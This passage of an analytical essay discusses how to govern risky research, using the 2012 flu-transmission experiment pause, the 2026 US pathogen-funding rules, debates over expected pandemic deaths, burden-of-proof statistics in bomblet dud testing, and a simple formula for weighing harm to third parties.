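In January 2012, Fouchier and other flu researchers agreed to stop the ferret experiments for 60 days so that people could find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" that the work raised. That goal set no clear threshold for resuming the work, so outsiders could not tell when the pause should end. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the researchers extended the pause and then ended it themselves a year after it began. Three of them had said that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries".

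In 2026 the White House went much further and banned federal funding for seven kinds of pathogen research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation find the wording vague. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial") quotes Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter rules, warning that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The government had already paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These projects may have other risks, but tuberculosis is very different from the pandemic viruses that started the dispute. With clearer criteria, researchers and officials could have agreed on such cases before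 any work stopped.

### What data cannot settle

People can agree on every number and still disagree about how much harm is acceptable. Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument, assumed that 10% of escapes would cause a pandemic with 140 million deaths, and calculated 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year. He said no ethics board would approve a research project with that toll. Fouchier rejected Klotz's assumptions and also argued that the next flu pandemic is far more likely to come from nature, since natural ones occur about every 30 years. Both comparisons are relevant, and no further measurement would show whether to judge the research by the standard for experiments on people, as Klotz did, or by the danger it might help to prevent, as Fouchier did.

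The burden of proof matters whenever the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is. Suppose a government tests 299 bomblets against a dud rate limit of 1%. If there are no duds, the manufacturer has shown that the rate is below the limit, and if there are seven or more, critics have shown that it is above. Any number from one to six proves neither claim, so the side that bears the burden of proof loses.

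It is usually fair to put the burden of proof on the people who want to use a capability, because they hold most of the records and receive most of the benefits. The case for this is stronger when a mistake would be hard to reverse. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that experiments that could start a pandemic should wait for a search for safer alternatives and a quantitative risk assessment, directed by people with no personal stake in the outcome. Fouchier objected that many of the safety arguments against his research apply equally to work on natural pathogens, and so don't justify restricting his research alone. Consistency would require either a similar burden for both kinds of research or evidence that the altered viruses are more dangerous.

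A heavy burden of proof also blocks some good products. A bomblet with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a dud only 22% of the time. A larger test would reduce this problem but would cost more. The 95% standard is also a choice, and King and colleagues mention that testers may demand 99% for very critical components, which would raise the required number of trials without a dud from 299 to 459.

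Finally, data cannot determine how to weigh users against third parties. Let B be the harm that a capability prevents for its users, H the harm it does to other people, and w the weight that a government gives to those other people. The capability is worth permitting if:

B > w × H

Suppose mines would save ten soldiers in a war and kill six farmers. The army should use the mines if every life counts equally, but not if each farmer's death counts double because the farmers neither chose the risk nor gained from it. Better records might change the estimates of deaths, but the government would still have to decide how much weight to give the farmers' deaths.
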